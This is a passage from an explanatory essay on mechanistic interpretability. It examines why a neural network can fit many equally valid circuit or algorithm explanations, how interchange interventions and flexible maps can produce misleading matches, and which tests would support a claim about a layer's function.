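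In the other strategy, researchers choose an algorithm first and then search for neurons that carry it out. They test each candidate with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm. Suppose the network runs on A = 1 and B = 0, but the neurons assigned to "A AND B" are given the activations they had in a run on A = 1 and B = 1. The algorithm now computes 1 AND NOT 1, which is 0, so the network's answer should also change from 1 to 0. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

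In this one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. With the other strategy, the researchers tried only two algorithms. Both reached 100 per cent accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways, not counting special cases of other fits.

They repeated the search in many networks while changing one condition at a time.

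| What changed | Interpretations of circuits | Placements of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers five neurons wide instead of two | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Four gates learned at once instead of one | Fewer | Fewer |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training continued to a much lower loss | Little change | Slightly fewer algorithms fitted |

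The medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true number of interpretations is higher, because in these experiments the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

The number of explanations grew with network size, though it could have fallen if larger networks had left most of their neurons idle. Learning several gates at once reduced the number, plausibly because a network with more tasks has fewer unused parts, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Large language models have far more tasks than these networks but also far more neurons, so we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger in them.

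Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several valid explanations, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on training.

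### How different the explanations are

Many of these explanations may differ only trivially. When they interpreted circuits, Méloux and colleagues excluded the simplest kind of duplicate, in which 0 and 1 swap meanings. But an example in their appendix, which lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in an XOR network, contains other near-duplicates. In half of the interpretations, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1). In the other half, the same neuron computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). The two readings come from applying different thresholds to the same activation.

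| Inputs that are 1 | Activation of the neuron | Read as NAND | Read as NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron has three activation levels, and each gate records only one of the two boundaries between them. The description "this neuron indicates how many inputs are 1" covers both readings, which conflict only because the method requires every description to have two values.

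The algorithms found in the same network are also closely related. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted. Two of them are

NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

and they fit the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two add a step that makes no difference in normal use. The totals for circuits have a similar weakness, since they include circuits that contain a smaller working one. The raw numbers therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree.

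Some of the disagreement is real, however. In the same network, two neurons qualify equally well as the place that computes A OR B, so the evidence doesn't support claiming that only one of them does. In larger networks, the alternatives can also differ in which inputs they handle. For example, with a single circle, an ideal Clock can add numbers that lie opposite each other on it, but an ideal Pizza can't.

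Méloux and colleagues accept that when several explanations pass, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any of them. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough for those who want a single one, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from the fact that a circuit can match the same simplified model in several ways. It compares circuits through compressed versions of their activations instead of looking for one correct match.

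### Which arrangement training chooses

Training sometimes picks the expected arrangement, but the others could be ignored only if it always did. A single layer of linear attention learned the gradient descent step that theorists had constructed for it, and all ten of Huang and colleagues' networks for finding the more common bit learned the textbook method. But in Elimadi's network for the same task, none of the ten softmax runs found the textbook solution.

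Some mechanisms also recur across many models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour instead of examining only the finished model. Their main example of a well-confirmed mechanism is the induction head, which researchers have followed through training in different settings. Even so, later studies complicated the original account by showing that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, and that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised the task in their weights.

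Models often develop the same mechanism in different places. Biderman and colleagues cite research comparing circuits across model sizes and stages of training, which found that the mechanisms stayed largely the same while the neurons involved changed considerably. In another study, the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses appeared in different layers depending on the seed. Findings like these support the claim that models of a certain kind develop induction heads, but not that a particular layer will contain them. In other experiments, even the mechanisms differed between runs.

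Another objection is that theory can sometimes predict what training will find. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point to simplified networks whose training they can describe exactly, simple laws that hold for large networks, and patterns that appear across many systems. Work on simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple patterns first, is another example. According to Biderman and colleagues, image classifiers first learn how the class averages differ, then learn more complicated statistics. Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples.

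These theories mostly predict overall properties, such as the loss or the order of learning, rather than what a given layer does. Simon and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice and expect their theory to fail in many small or specially constructed networks. Researchers have documented surprising solutions in most detail in such networks. Theory can also describe a layer correctly and show that its label is wrong. In the network with two multiplications, the conservation law precisely predicts the final weights, which almost never fit the labels "doubler" and "tripler".

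The published cases show that unexpected solutions are a realistic possibility, but not how often they occur. Surprising results are probably overrepresented, because a network that works as its designer intended makes a less interesting paper. The rate matters because if nine out of ten modules of some kind did their intended job, the design would be fairly good evidence of what the next one does. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose networks before knowing what they had learned and report every result.

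### When causal matching is too easy

Researchers found the surprising solutions by analysing networks carefully, so some tests can tell arrangements apart. Copying states between puzzles showed what the modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model contained, and measuring the logits distinguished the Pizza from the Clock. The claim that common tests fail is therefore most convincing for weak tests, such as looking at an attention pattern or training a probe. Interchange interventions are much stronger, but they also have a weakness when researchers can freely choose how to match a network to an algorithm.

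Under causal abstraction, the theory behind these interventions, a network implements an algorithm if corresponding changes to the two always have corresponding effects. Networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search learns a map, usually a rotation, from the layer's activations to new coordinates. It swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back to activations and lets the network continue. Training adjusts only the map, so that the network's answers match the algorithm's answers after the corresponding swap as often as possible.

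*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of its activations leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute which inputs the swapped activations came from, calculate the algorithm's answer and set the activations so that the network produces it. The agreement comes from the map, so it provides no information about how the network normally computes.

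Their experiments came close to this extreme. In one task, a small network received four items and had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two results agreed. With rotations, the network matched an algorithm that makes these comparisons in turn much less well in the third layer than in the earlier layers, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. A non-linear map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights. The match to one algorithm, whose first step only copies the first item, never rose much above 50 per cent, probably because the maps were still not flexible enough.

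Another task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to". With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained language models of every size they tried. This goes further than their theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training.

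The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen in training, so the map had apparently memorised much of what it needed. Rotations were more informative, since their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own ability improved. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did, and the researchers say they can't formally justify their intuition that rotations are closer to the truth.

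*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends causal abstraction. It defines implementation relative to a set of permitted maps, so a result obtained by allowing every map doesn't refute one obtained with rotations. It leaves open exactly which maps to permit. The paper compares the problem to arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle, who showed that simple theories of computation trivially count far too many physical systems as running a given program. It also adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it.

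The problem remains even when the maps are restricted to linear ones. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a layer's activations and make them look like one working variable. For example, when a network adds 27 and 64, a layer might store both the tens digit of the answer, t = 9, and the carry from the last digits, c = 1. The carry is already included in t, and later layers would read only t.

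A researcher looking for the carry could use the coordinates u = c and v = t − c. This change of coordinates is linear and reversible, since t = u + v.

| Sum | c | t | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 18 + 11 = 29 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 27 + 64, with u from 18 + 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

After the swap, the network answers 81, as an algorithm that had lost its carry would. The two answers match for every pair of sums, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent even though nothing after this layer uses c. With v = t − 3c instead, the same swap would lower the answer by 30, so the map determines what the "carry" does.

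The researchers found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Like the map in the example, this one could also be trained to make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. Deleting the two dimensions that the map used for the carry lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. So addition hardly depends on those dimensions, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model could compensate for the deletion and hide some of its effect. They conclude that an explanation must match the network under intervention to be faithful, but that such a match doesn't prove it is.

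### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument supports the weak conclusion that a claim about what a layer does needs testing. That conclusion requires only that unexpected solutions occur in practice and that the evidence for the claim would look the same if gradient descent had found one. A designer's label, a construction and a suggestive attention pattern often don't rule out such solutions. The objections narrow the conclusion but don't remove it. A layer's design can be sufficient evidence of its function when the architecture leaves no alternative, and it is stronger evidence when researchers have repeatedly confirmed the same mechanism in similar networks.

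Neither the experiments of Méloux and colleagues nor the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues shows that layers have no determinate function, which would mean that no claim about a layer's function could be correct. Showing this would require incompatible descriptions that differ in substance and still fit after every possible test. The experiments hold the standard of evidence fixed and restrict the descriptions to logic gates. The neuron that can be read as NAND or NOR still has three definite levels of activation. The theorem shows only that a standard that permits every map is useless.

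Variation between runs doesn't establish the strong conclusion either. Two networks may divide a multiplication differently between their layers, but each layer still does something definite. The weights of a trained network are known, and they determine what would happen after any change to any layer. The open question is which short description best summarises those facts, and the answer can depend on whether someone wants to predict errors, edit the network or compare it with another.

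The evidence does support a more limited version of the strong conclusion, which is that some jobs don't belong to any single layer. When later layers cancel part of what earlier ones wrote, or a backup takes over after an ablation, the question "which layer does this?" may have no good answer, although the network as a whole still computes the result in a definite way.

### Tests that would support a claim

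Biderman and colleagues recommend treating an interpretation as a hypothesis that predicts when a model will succeed, when it will fail and which changes would alter its behaviour. They also want researchers to decide explicitly which kinds of variation a claim should cover. For example, someone who averages over seeds has assumed that differences between seeds don't matter.

Following a mechanism through training can provide better evidence than examining the finished network. In one study, researchers noticed that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improved. By changing when this representation appeared, they confirmed that it led to the improvement. In another study, researchers trained hundreds of small models and related their attention patterns to their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This tests whether a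 pattern predicts anything beyond the examples that suggested it.

Untrained networks are a useful control because, as Biderman and colleagues note, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps can both yield plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Changing the dataset is also a useful check, since single neurons in the language model BERT can seem to represent simple concepts only because the researchers looked at a narrow set of texts.

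| Test | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Remove the component, alone and together with likely backups | Treating information as used because a probe can read it, or a component as idle because another replaces it |
| Patch between inputs that differ in the proposed variable | Mistaking a correlation for an effect on the answer |
| Restrict the map and test it on new inputs | Crediting the network with a calculation that the map performs |
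| Find an input or a change for which rival explanations predict different results | Accepting one of several explanations that fit equally well |
| Run the same analysis on an untrained network | Attributing to training what comes from the architecture, the data or the method |
| Train a network of equal size without the component | Crediting the component for performance that has another source |
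| Make the same change in other layers | Locating a job in a layer merely because a change there works |
| Repeat the analysis with other seeds | Presenting a feature of one run as a feature of the design |
| Follow the component through training | Mistaking a remnant of early training for something the finished network needs |
| Test the prediction on unfamiliar kinds of input | Mistaking a shortcut that works on one dataset for the general mechanism |

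The tests needed to support a claim about a layer's function depend on how many networks the claim covers. "The second layer of this transformer finds the last unclosed bracket" is about one network, so patching and ablation in that network can support it, and results from other seeds are irrelevant. "Transformers find the last unclosed bracket in their second layer" also requires the same result in most training runs, and the varied attention patterns that Wen and colleagues found are evidence against it.
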